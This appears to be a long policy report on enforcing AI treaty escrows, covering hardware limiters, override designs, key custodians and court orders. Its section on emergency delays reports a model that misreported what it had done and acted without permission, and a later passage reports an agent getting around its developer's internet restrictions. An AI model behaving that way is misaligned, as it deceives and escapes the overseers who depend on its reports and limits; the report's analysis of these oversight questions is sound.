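In February 2021 Nvidia introduced the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limit on mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earn money by running many calculations, called hashes, on their cards. Nvidia wanted to discourage them from using the RTX 3060, so it cut the card's mining speed by about half without slowing games. A cap on AI training that still lets the owner run models would have a similar purpose.

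*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes a reply posted on 19 February, in which Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware "prevents removal of the hash rate limiter." The driver is the software a computer uses to control the card.

In March, Nvidia itself removed the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that a test driver released to developers and Windows testers lacked the complete code for the limit. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development." According to Notebookcheck, the driver raised the card's mining speed from 25 million to between 45 and 50 million hashes per second. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies remained available for download.

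Nvidia then updated the limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explains that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver and would not work with the faulty one. Nvidia could thus restore the limit on cards it had yet to sell, but customers who already had the first cards could still use the faulty driver.

Nvidia extended the updated limit to the rest of its RTX 30 series, except the RTX 3090. The mining company NiceHash was already working on a way around it.

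| Date | Cards | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | First RTX 3060 cards, with the limit | about 50% |
| March 2021 | The same cards, with Nvidia's faulty driver | 100%, in some configurations |
| August 2021 | Cards with the updated limit, using NiceHash's software | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | Most cards with the updated limit | 100% |
| Later in 2022 | The last two models, with a third version of the limit | 90% |

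The Polish site Benchmark.pl independently confirmed the full unlock, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. The unlock did not yet work on the RTX 3050 or the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reports a later partial unlock for both cards. NiceHash did not reveal how it achieved the full unlock, and Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumes that the company wanted to keep Nvidia from fixing the weakness.

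Nvidia made the March mistake itself, without any attacker. Because the driver came from Nvidia, the handshake may well have worked as intended. An escrow that accepts only signed software has the same weakness, because the signer can approve the wrong file. Requiring several signatures would help only if each signer tested the software independently.

NiceHash's progress suggests that even a partial bypass can make a lock much less useful. In the earlier example of a chip escrow, the recipient could run its chips for 2.4 hours a day in the first year. If a bypass gave it 70 percent of full use, it would have seven times its agreed allowance. It could also keep the bypass secret, since a state would have no reason to advertise it the way NiceHash did.

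### Intel's paid features

Intel's program began in 2021 as Software Defined Silicon and later became Intel On Demand. It covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, Intel's line of server processors. These processors contained accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular kinds of work. Customers could pay extra to switch some of them on after buying the processor.

To activate a feature through Intel's Linux driver, the owner first wrote a certificate with a key into the processor's permanent memory. The owner then loaded the purchased license, a signed file, and the processor checked it against the key. If the signature was valid, the processor changed its settings, and the feature became fully available after the owner turned the machine off and on again. Such a license could unlock a feature permanently, whereas Petrie's licenses add an allowance that the chip uses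 up.

Intel appears to have ended its On Demand program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* cites a report by the Linux news site Phoronix that Intel archived the program's public code repository in November 2025, closing it to further changes. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* adds that Intel had removed most of the support pages from its website and stopped updating the software, with little public explanation. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, the newer Xeon 6 processors don't offer On Demand.

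Intel does not appear to have explained publicly what happens to existing licenses. Because the processor stores them in its own memory, features that customers already activated should keep working without Intel's help. If Intel no longer issues licenses, customers who planned to buy one later own circuits they can't switch on. There is no report that Intel has unlocked the remaining features for everyone.

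A recipient that had to request its last license in year five could end up in the same position even if no incumbent made a hostile decision. The company that issued the licenses might have stopped supporting the product by then, as Intel seems to have done within about four years of unveiling its own.

### Who could bring the limits back

| Limit | Who ended it | How long it lasted | Who could restore it |
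|---|---|---|---|
| GPS Selective Availability | The US president | 1990 to 2000, with a break of about ten months | The president, but not on GPS III satellites |
| Nvidia's first limit | Nvidia, by mistake | A few weeks | Nvidia, on new cards |
| Nvidia's updated limit | NiceHash | About a year on most cards | Nvidia, on new cards or with new drivers that owners accepted |
| Intel On Demand | Each buyer, with a license from Intel | Until the buyer activated the feature | Unclear; no report describes Intel switching off a paid feature |

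The GPS promise is the only one of these that a government made and kept, but it was unusually easy to keep. Corrections from ground stations had already made the added errors less useful, and American companies stood to gain from better receivers. In its talking points, the government estimated the market for GPS applications at $8 billion in 2000 and expected it to double by 2003. Officials at the briefing knew of no opposition to the change at home or abroad. Incumbents that release a frontier model or lift a training cap may lose a lead they value far more than the United States valued the GPS errors.

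No other state had given anything up in return for the better GPS signal. If Clinton had decided against the change, foreign users would have been disappointed but no worse off than before. The recipient in the five-year bargain, by contrast, would have spent those years holding back its own AI training.

The United States lifted its limit on GPS only once it had another way to deny the signal, which should also worry a recipient. Incumbents might lift a training cap on time because they had found another way to stop the recipient's chips, perhaps by withholding spare parts or attacking its data centers. The recipient would then get the computing power the treaty promised but could still lose it.

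The commercial cases are imperfect guides to AI chips, for different reasons. Nvidia was trying to make a consumer product less attractive to miners, and an imperfect limit could still do that for a while. A lock on AI chips might last much more or less than the year or so that Nvidia's did, because its designers could spend much more on tamper resistance and a state could spend much more than NiceHash on breaking it. Intel may have given up partly because its customers could refuse to pay for extra features or choose a competitor's processors. A state that depends on a few foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips could not put the same pressure on them.

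## Stopping a scheduled release in an emergency

When the US government bought GPS satellites that couldn't add errors to their signals, it gave up the power to restore its old limit on accuracy. A recipient would want an escrow to remove the same kind of power, but then nobody could stop the release if bad news arrived just before it. OpenAI got such news in September 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that internal safety tests had led OpenAI to drop its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

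The launch was days or weeks away, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to start the next day. In the Journal's article, which Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better at finishing difficult work, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up too easily.

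This was a product release, so OpenAI would have kept the weights and could have withdrawn the model later. The company also had good commercial reasons to go ahead, which makes its alarm easy to believe. An incumbent in year five would have the opposite motive, because a delay would protect its lead.

On 17 November, 50 days after the Journal's report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI alone decided that one model fell below its standard and that the next met it. A recipient that had waited five years would find it hard to let an incumbent make that decision alone.

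### The case for each kind of lock

Supporters of an irrevocable release expect that incumbents with the power to stop it would use that power to delay it. Incumbents would usually have a reason, since even models that companies consider fit for sale have some worrying test results. By year five, the recipient would have little left to bargain with. A recipient that foresaw this when signing the agreement might refuse to limit its training at all.

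A late alarm would also be less believable for an old model than it was for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was new. The incumbents would normally keep a readable copy of the sealed weights, so they would have had five years to study them. By then, other developers might have published equally capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months. At that pace, downloadable models would have caught up with the sealed one at least three years before it opened, unless the treaty's cap kept anyone from training them. Opening the escrow would then add little danger, but the recipient would also gain little.

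An override is a power to stop or delay a scheduled opening. The case for having one is that nobody can undo a mistaken release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in July 2025 when he postponed the company's first release of open weights in years, about a week before the planned date. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The company published the weights on 5 August.

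Özcan and colleagues add that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Legal conditions are also hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its open models. An escrow would deliver the weights to one state instead of the whole world, which is safer as long as that state doesn't publish them or lose control of them.

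New evidence about an old model could still emerge close to its release date. Researchers might find a way to get dangerous help from it that earlier tests missed, or a similar model might cause a disaster elsewhere. Incumbents would have had less time to study any newer models they had deposited since.

### How much choice to leave for later

Economists have studied the same conflict in retirement saving. A worker who knows she will be tempted to overspend could lock her savings away, but then she couldn't use them in an emergency. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines which choices she should leave herself.

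In their model, she spends c now and saves k for later. When the time comes, she chooses the amounts that maximize

θU(c) + βW(k)

where U and W measure how much she values spending now and later. Her need to spend now is θ, and only she can observe it. The factor β is at most 1, and the lower it is, the stronger the temptation. While planning ahead, she weighs the same two terms with β equal to 1, so she trusts her later self to judge the need but not to resist the temptation.

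Suppose that her need will be either 0.8 or 1.2. With only two possible needs, the best plan depends on whether β is above or below the ratio of the lower need to the higher, which is about 0.67. If β is 0.5, the temptation is strong enough that she would use any extra spending allowed for the high need even when her need was low, so she does best to fix one amount in advance. If β is 0.8, she does best to leave herself a choice between a smaller and a larger amount.

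Incumbents face a similar temptation in year five, and they may be the only ones who know how serious the danger is. A power to delay is worth having if they would use it only when the danger was grave. But if they want a delay enough to request one even without an emergency, the recipient learns nothing from the request, and the treaty might as well not allow it.

The conflict would disappear if an outsider could verify the need. The worker could then sign a contract that released extra money only in real emergencies. For an escrow, an independent laboratory with access to the sealed model could verify the emergency, if both sides accepted its verdict. No treaty laboratory had to confirm OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public has mostly had to rely on the company's account.

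When the need can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues find that everyone above a certain level of need should have the same spending and saving. Under some conditions, the whole plan reduces to a minimum level of saving, and they suggest that similar reasoning can justify caps on government spending. The equivalent for an escrow is a maximum delay. Incumbents with a small worry could ask for two weeks, but even those claiming the gravest danger would get at most, for example, 90 days.

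Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best plan may include "money burning," or deliberate waste, even with only two levels of need. Making the larger amount wasteful can be worthwhile because it discourages someone with a small need from choosing it. A treaty could similarly penalize incumbents for each week of delay, perhaps by making them destroy some of their own chips. Paying the recipient would be less wasteful, but it might give the recipient a reason to provoke a delay.

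Halac and Yared apply this line of work to governments that tend to overspend. They note that a fiscal constitution can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best. Unlike Amador and colleagues, they study shocks that persist. A danger in a sealed model would also persist, since its weights don't change.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that opening the escrow would be dangerous, and that the danger would cost 100 units. An irrevocable opening then has an expected cost of

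0.05 × 100 = 5

With an unlimited override, the incumbents prevent every dangerous opening, but half the time they abuse the power, at a cost of 20:

0.5 × 20 = 10

The third option is a single delay of limited length. It fails to prevent 40 percent of the dangers, because some are still there when it ends. The incumbents abuse it just as often, but each abuse costs only 4:

0.05 × 100 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 + 2 = 4

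The limited delay is best by a small margin, but the order changes with the probability of danger.

| Chance of danger | Irrevocable opening | Unlimited override | One limited delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 25% | 25 | 10 | 12 |

The irrevocable opening has the lowest expected loss if the chance of danger is below 3.3 percent, the limited delay if it is between 3.3 and 20 percent, and the unlimited override if it is above 20 percent.

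At a 5 percent chance of danger, the limited delay is worse than the irrevocable opening if the incumbents abuse the delay more than 75 percent of the time, or if it misses more than 60 percent of the dangers. The delay is worse than the unlimited override if the incumbents abuse their power less than 12.5 percent of the time.

The harm from the danger is probably the hardest input to agree on. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, the loss would be 50 with the irrevocable opening, 22 with the limited delay and still only 10 with the unlimited override. Someone who believes that a released model could cause a global catastrophe will therefore want the unlimited override even if the incumbents often abuse it. A recipient that considers such fears exaggerated, or thinks that losing the promised access would threaten its survival, will want no override. More arithmetic won't settle this disagreement,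 because the two sides would use different numbers.

Adding up the harms also ignores who suffers them. Almost all the harm from an abusive delay falls on the recipient, while a dangerous model could harm everyone. If the mere possibility of abuse kept the recipient from signing, both sides would lose the treaty.

### What a limited override could look like

An override that only allows delay would not let anyone delete the file, change its contents or add conditions. The treaty would also have to set a limit on the delay in advance. OpenAI's delays offer a rough guide. It postponed the release of its open weights by about 25 days in 2025. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later. Fifty days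 passed between the news about GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of its successor. A limit of 90 days would have covered all three, although a government might need longer than a company.

OpenAI could use its time to build a better model, but delaying a release doesn't improve a model already sealed in escrow. The incumbents and the recipient could still use the delay to test the model together, repair software it might attack, or agree on security rules for the recipient's data centers. The incumbents could also offer a safer model as a substitute. The recipient would have to be free to refuse it, because otherwise the incumbents could use the override to replace a good model with a poor one.

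If the incumbents could renew a 90-day delay, they could turn it into a permanent one, so the treaty should allow only one. A written promise not to renew it would be another promise that the incumbents could break. The locks described earlier could enforce the limit. Nobody appears to have published this combination, which would work as follows:

1. On the day of signing, the recipient gets the encrypted weights and two locked copies of the key.
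2. The first copy opens on the agreed date, but only if at least four of twelve custodians contribute their shares.
3. The second copy has no custodians. A time-lock opens it 90 days after the agreed date.

To delay the release, nine custodians would have to withhold their shares, which would leave only three shares, too few to open the first copy. After 90 days, the second copy would open without the custodians' involvement, so they could not use the override again.

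In the nine-state scheme, a low threshold would make theft easier. Here the first copy also has a time-lock, so even all twelve custodians together couldn't open it before the date. The low threshold also means the custodians could lose eight of the twelve shares and still open the first copy on time. The second copy has weaker protection, because the operators of the time-lock could open it without any custodian if they signed early.

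The recipient could hold some of the shares itself. With three of the twelve, it would need only one other custodian's help to open the file on time, and the incumbents would need all nine other custodians to agree to a delay. With a fourth share, the recipient could open the file alone on the agreed date, and the override could not stop it. A recipient might support a delay in a real emergency, because a dangerous model could harm its own people first, and its agreement would be good evidence that the alarm was genuine.

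Requiring so many refusals reduces abuse but also makes it harder to stop a dangerous release. In the invented example, suppose a stricter threshold cut the rate of abuse from 50 to 25 percent but raised the share of missed dangers from 40 to 55 percent. The expected loss would fall slightly, from 4 to 3.75. If the share of missed dangers rose to 65 percent instead, the expected loss would rise to 4.25.

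Encryption can't force custodians to explain why they withheld their shares, but a treaty could require them to publish a signed statement within a week, with the test results behind the decision. Some of those results might help people misuse the model, so the public version might have to omit them while the recipient's experts saw the full evidence. A custodian could still lie, but the signed record might embarrass it later. Custodians that lost their shares should have to say so too, because otherwise staying silent would become the easiest way to delay a release without giving a reason.

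### Emergency councils on Ethereum networks

Some blockchain networks already give a small group emergency powers over other people's property. These networks process transactions themselves and rely on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, to secure the results. A flaw in their software could let a thief take all the funds they hold within minutes, so many have a security council that can change the software immediately. The council could also use that power to take users' money, so users need protection from it too.

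L2BEAT, a website that rates these networks, sets requirements to address this conflict. For its middle rating, a council needs at least eight members, at least 75 percent of whom must agree to act, and outsiders must hold enough seats to block a decision. Anyone else who wants to change the software must first give users at least seven days to withdraw their money. For the top rating, the notice period rises to 30 days, and the council may skip it only for errors that the blockchain's own software can detect, such as two contradictory proofs about the same transactions. An AI treaty could not easily copy that last rule, because no program can settle whether a model is too dangerous to release.

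Arbitrum, one of the largest of these networks, has a twelve-member council elected by holders of its tokens. An emergency change needs no notice but requires nine members to agree, so any four can block it. Ordinary changes need a public vote and then a wait of more than two weeks. After an emergency, the council has to publish a report explaining what it did and why.

In April 2026, thieves stole about $290 million from a project called KelpDAO and moved some of the money to Arbitrum. The council used its emergency power to freeze roughly 30,000 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $70 million, although the theft had not come from a flaw in Arbitrum's own software. The freeze showed that nine people could freeze an account for reasons other than a fault in the network, even if few people would side with the thieves in this case. The custodians of an escrow might likewise start by delaying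 the release of a dangerous model and later delay releases for other good reasons, such as a border conflict or a human rights abuse.

ZKsync, another Ethereum network, put stricter limits on how long a freeze could last. Under rules it introduced in 2024, three of twelve council members could freeze the network for up to 12 hours, and nine could freeze it for up to seven days. Once the council had used the longer freeze, the software did not allow another until the network had been upgraded. This comes close to allowing a single delay of fixed length, although the council could use the longer freeze again after each upgrade.

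An emergency doesn't always call for such powers. In April 2025 someone used a compromised administrator account to create about $5 million worth of ZKsync's tokens. The council offered the hacker 10 percent as a reward for returning the rest, and the hacker accepted within days.

These councils have an easier task than the custodians of an escrow would. Their members usually want the network to keep running, because a long freeze would drive its users away. Users who distrust a planned change can also withdraw their money during the notice period, but an escrow's recipient in year five can't undo the restraint it has already shown.

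### Releasing computing power in steps

Mistakes are easier to correct with computing power than with model weights. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, after an agent got around the company's internet restrictions. By mid-November it had resumed the training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The pause delayed the training, but OpenAI could resume it on the same chips.

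An escrow could therefore unlock a quarter of the recipient's chips at a time, for example every three months. If something went wrong after the first step, the incumbents could stop those chips and hold back the rest. In the invented example, a danger that appeared at the first step might do 25 units of harm instead of 100, or 1.25 on average at a 5 percent chance. Suppose the incumbents could also delay each step once, abused this power half the time, and did the recipient 1 unit of harm with each abuse. The four steps would add 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, for a total of 3.25, less than the 4 for a single limited delay.

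But if the danger appeared only after the last step, when nobody could stop the chips, the total would be 5 + 2 = 7, which is worse than for an irrevocable opening on one day. Steps help only if signs of trouble at full scale appear at a smaller scale. A large training run may show no such signs, because the recipient might not attempt it until it had all its chips.

Inspectors would also have to act quickly. A quarter of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could reach the proposed training cap in about 28 hours, and stopping them afterwards would not undo the training.

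The incumbents' power to stop the chips would have to end at some point, or they would hold an unlimited override. Each step of the release could end with a permanent unlock. For example, after three months without incident, the first quarter of the chips would no longer need anyone's approval to run. The incumbents would have a period to test each step, and the recipient would gain chips that the incumbents could no longer switch off.

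Weights allow only a weaker version of this. The incumbents could let the recipient use the model over the internet in year four, when they could still cut off access, and then hand over the key in year five. They could also release a smaller model first and see how the recipient protected it. Each release of weights would still be final. If there were a problem with the first model, the incumbents could withhold the second but could not recover the first.

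## Court orders and government demands on key-holders

The twelve custodians in a limited override would decide for themselves whether to delay a release. But each would also be subject to a government, and a judge or minister might want to make the decision instead. A court can order the people who hold the keys to use them, and punish them if they refuse.

### An order to use an administrator's keys

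In February 2022 someone stole 120,000 ether, then worth about $325 million, from Wormhole, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. A year later some of the proceeds were in Oasis, a privately owned app. Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) held the deposits. Oasis could replace some of the contracts' code through a multisig, an account that can be used only when enough of its key-holders sign.

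On 16 February 2023, outside security researchers showed Oasis how it could retrieve the thief's deposits. Five days later, the High Court of England and Wales ordered the company to "take all necessary steps" to do so, according to FXStreet (2023). Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that the trading firm Jump Crypto, not a government body, obtained the order. Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* explains that Oasis added an authorized third party, probably Jump, to its multisig. That party then changed the contract's code and took the assets, which FXStreet valued at $140 million.

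CoinDesk (2023) quotes Oasis's assurance that the access was there "with the sole intention to protect user assets," but that purpose did not limit what the court could order. Escrow custodians might also have extra powers for purposes such as replacing a lost share or repairing a software flaw, and a judge could order them to use those powers for something else. Oasis complied by admitting a new key-holder. In the nine-state key plan, six states under similar orders could issue new shares to custodians chosen by a court.

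### Lavabit's keys and the keys Apple didn't have

In 2013, investigators interested in one of the more than 400,000 users of the American e-mail provider Lavabit demanded the company's private encryption keys. South Carolina Law Review's *In Re: Under Seal* notes that anyone with a private key could have compromised every user's data. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and a district court held the company in contempt and fined it $5,000 a day until it complied, according to ACLU of Virginia's *In Re: Grand Jury Proceedings*. Levison handed over the keys and soon closed the company because he believed it could no longer claim to offer secure e-mail.

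A federal appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014 without deciding whether the government may demand a provider's master keys, as Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* points out. The court did not reach that question because Levison's single-sentence objection in the lower court had not preserved his argument for appeal, as Homan and Kincaid (2013) explain in *United States v. Lavabit*. A university or foundation that held a share of an escrow key could lose on the same grounds if it had no lawyers ready when the order came.

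Apple designed Advanced Data Protection so that it would have no keys to hand over. Users' devices generate and store the keys to their iCloud data, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a lawful request, according to The Record. In January 2025 the British Home Office served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order to change a service so that the state can use its surveillance powers. The notice reportedly required Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. Companies may not reveal such a notice even to the US Congress, according to the British policy research group FIPR (2025). The public learned about this one from the Washington Post.

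Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users on 24 February 2025 and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in March. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the parties' names secret, according to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025). A later court document, reported by Computer Weekly, described the notice as covering all iCloud data, including that of users outside Britain. The document relied on "assumed facts," which the government had not confirmed.

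In August 2025 the United States announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case that October, but by then the dispute had resumed, as Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports. On 4 August 2026 the civil rights group Liberty (2026) announced that the tribunal had notified it of a second complaint from Apple. According to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026), the new demand concerns users in Britain.

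The British government could ask for a redesign because Apple runs iCloud and can change it at any time, but nobody can redesign an encrypted file already in a recipient's vault. A government would have to approach whoever builds the lock before the signing, and it might do so in secret.

Secrecy would also make it hard for custodians to warn the recipient about an order. They could publish a signed statement every month that they had received no orders, and stop when one arrived. But a government might order them to keep publishing it.

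Lavabit and Apple both responded to government demands by withdrawing a service, which kept future users from relying on a promise the companies couldn't keep. If an escrow custodian withdrew by destroying its key share, it would make it harder for a government to open the escrow early, but it would help a government that wanted to keep the escrow shut.

### When nobody holds a key

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes people's cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, arguing that contracts nobody could change were not property, so OFAC had no power over them, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). They lost in the district court but won on appeal in November 2024, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency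 Mixer*.

As the law firm BCLP summarizes the reasoning, the Tornado Cash contracts could not be property under the two sanctions laws in question because the people behind them had permanently given up control and nobody could keep anyone else from using them. BCLP adds that this reasoning would probably not help networks whose operators keep some control. Oasis had some control through its multisig, and the operators of drand also have some.

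The ruling did not protect the software's developers. Federal prosecutors tried one of them, Roman Storm, and in August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges.

Rivest's time-lock puzzle is the closest equivalent in an escrow. Once its maker has erased the secret primes and the recipient has the file, there is no key-holder for a court to command. Governments could still prosecute the maker or forbid their citizens from helping to solve the puzzle. Congress could also rewrite the sanctions laws, since the appeals court only interpreted the existing ones. But courts would also have no one they could order to delay the release if the sealed model turned out to be dangerous.

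### The Defense Department's threat to Anthropic

An AI developer usually keeps a readable copy of its own model, so a government that wants access could go to the developer instead of the custodians. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, threatened to compel the company's cooperation. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

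The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop working with it. He also warned that the department might instead compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The court's account of the meeting mentions no demand for a copy of the weights.

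The government chose the designation. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. The case was about the designation and the orders to stop doing business with the company, so the court did not decide whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to provide a model.

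Anthropic's win in court did not immediately settle the matter. Fortune (2026) predicted that the government would fight the ruling, and a few days later a senior official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Judges had also disagreed about temporary protection. One blocked the government's measures on 27 March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in a separate case, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The August ruling came six months after the designation. If custodians needed that long to overturn an order not to open an escrow, the order would delay the opening by twice the 90 days in the earlier example.

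Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Hegseth had similarly told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The worry is reasonable for a military that relies on one company's model. But an escrow deliberately gives custodians a veto, and a government that feels threatened may be no more willing to accept a custodian's veto than a supplier's.

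The case is also fairly strong evidence that handing over a model can end the supplier's control of it, which is good news for a recipient. The department had worried that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. By August nobody disputed that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model it had delivered. It also couldn't see the department's prompts or technically enforce its usage policy. The department's concession is stronger evidence because it had good reason to look for a way Anthropic could interfere. The model could still have hidden flaws. The government conceded only that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

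A government's power to compel companies might even help a recipient when the treaty is signed. Governments would make the treaty, but companies own many of the best models, so an incumbent government might need a law like the Defense Production Act to make a reluctant company deposit a model. The government could later use the same law to stop the company from depositing newer models.

### How far one government can reach

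A treaty could place custodians in several countries so that no single government could command enough of them. But a government may also have power over custodians abroad, as Britain's demands on an American company suggest. In this invented example, any four of the seven custodians can open an escrow, so any four can also block it by refusing.

| Custodian | Location | Tie to the United States |
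|---|---|---|
| University | United States | Local law |
| Bank | United States | Local law |
| Foundation | Switzerland | Stores its share with an American cloud company |
| Security firm | Singapore | American parent company |
| Research institute | Brazil | None |
| Government agency | India | None |
| Government agency | China | None |

Only two custodians are in the United States, but the US government might be able to compel four to follow its orders. It could then open the escrow early or keep it shut without any other state's help.

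In general, a government that can command k of n custodians can do neither alone as long as

k ≤ t − 1 and k ≤ n − t

where t is the number of shares needed to open the escrow. With nine custodians and a threshold of five, one government could command up to four without being able to open or block. With a threshold of six it could command only three, and with a threshold of eight only one. A threshold near the middle leaves the most room for legal ties that the drafters overlooked.

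A government can also block an escrow without mentioning it. If the United States put broad sanctions on the recipient, American custodians might have to stop dealing with it, as American users had to stop dealing with Tornado Cash. A government could also appoint a new head of the agency that holds a share of the key. The new head might refuse to cooperate, and the recipient would have no order to challenge.

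Spreading custodians across countries works best if other governments are willing to defend them. Britain reportedly dropped its first demand on Apple after a dispute with the United States, which had an interest in protecting a large American company. A small country might be less willing to quarrel with the United States over a custodian that was helping a foreign recipient.

Time-locks could also limit the effect of a court order. If the escrow used a time-lock in addition to the shares, as in the limited override, custodians couldn't obey an order to open it early. They could also give the recipient their shares on the day of signing, each locked until the opening date. A later order to withhold the shares would then have no effect, but the custodians would lose the power to delay a dangerous release.

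### Immunity for a uranium reserve

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already keeps a reserve for other states under legal protections that an escrow could copy. Its fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds low-enriched uranium for countries that can't buy reactor fuel because of sanctions, shortages or political disruption, according to Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*. The reserve gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also produce material for weapons. Вологодская's *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (2026) reports that it contains 90 tonnes in 60 containers, enough to fuel one standard 1,000-megawatt reactor. The bank was still full in January 2026, so it has probably never had to supply a country in a crisis.

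The IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017) makes the IAEA the legal owner of the uranium it stores in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium, or interfere with it through its government, courts or parliament. An escrow with the same protection would be safe, at least on paper, from the kind of order the High Court gave Oasis and from a new law passed to get around the treaty.

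Kazakh officials and the plant's operator normally need the consent of the IAEA's director general to enter the bank. They don't need it for safety inspections, the operator's agreed work, or an actual or threatened emergency that requires urgent action. The operator must record each visit and report it to the IAEA, which may add its own locks and seals.

These exceptions make sense for uranium. A container holds about a tonne and a half, so the IAEA would probably notice if one went missing, and firefighters may have to enter quickly. But an inspector could copy a key share in minutes without removing anything, and a report afterwards wouldn't make the share secret again. A treaty escrow would need much narrower exceptions, or a module that erased its share when someone opened it. Erasure would protect the secret but also let the host destroy the share.

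Besides protecting property, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) grants IAEA officials immunity from arrest and detention in Kazakhstan, unless they are Kazakh citizens. Kazakh citizens are still immune from prosecution for what they say and do in their official work, and their official papers are protected. If an escrow used the same rules, each key share would be safer with a foreigner than with a citizen of the host country. But the foreigner's own government could still threaten to punish them when they went home, unless it had also granted them immunity.

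If Kazakhstan broke the agreement, the IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators. Each side would choose one, and those two would choose the third. If either step took more than six months, the president of the International Court of Justice could make the appointment. A host that wanted to stall could therefore delay the panel by about a year. Uranium would still be useful by then, but a model could have lost much of its value, so an escrow would need arbitrators in place from the start, with the power to rule within days.

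The agreement also has to last until the escrow opens. It took effect on 31 January 2017 for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless either side gives at least a year's notice. The deadline to prevent the first renewal passed in January 2026, and there is no report that either side gave notice. A five-year escrow would need a host agreement that neither side could end before the opening. If the escrow contained chips, drafters might have to protect it for longer, because the recipient would still need the chips after the opening.

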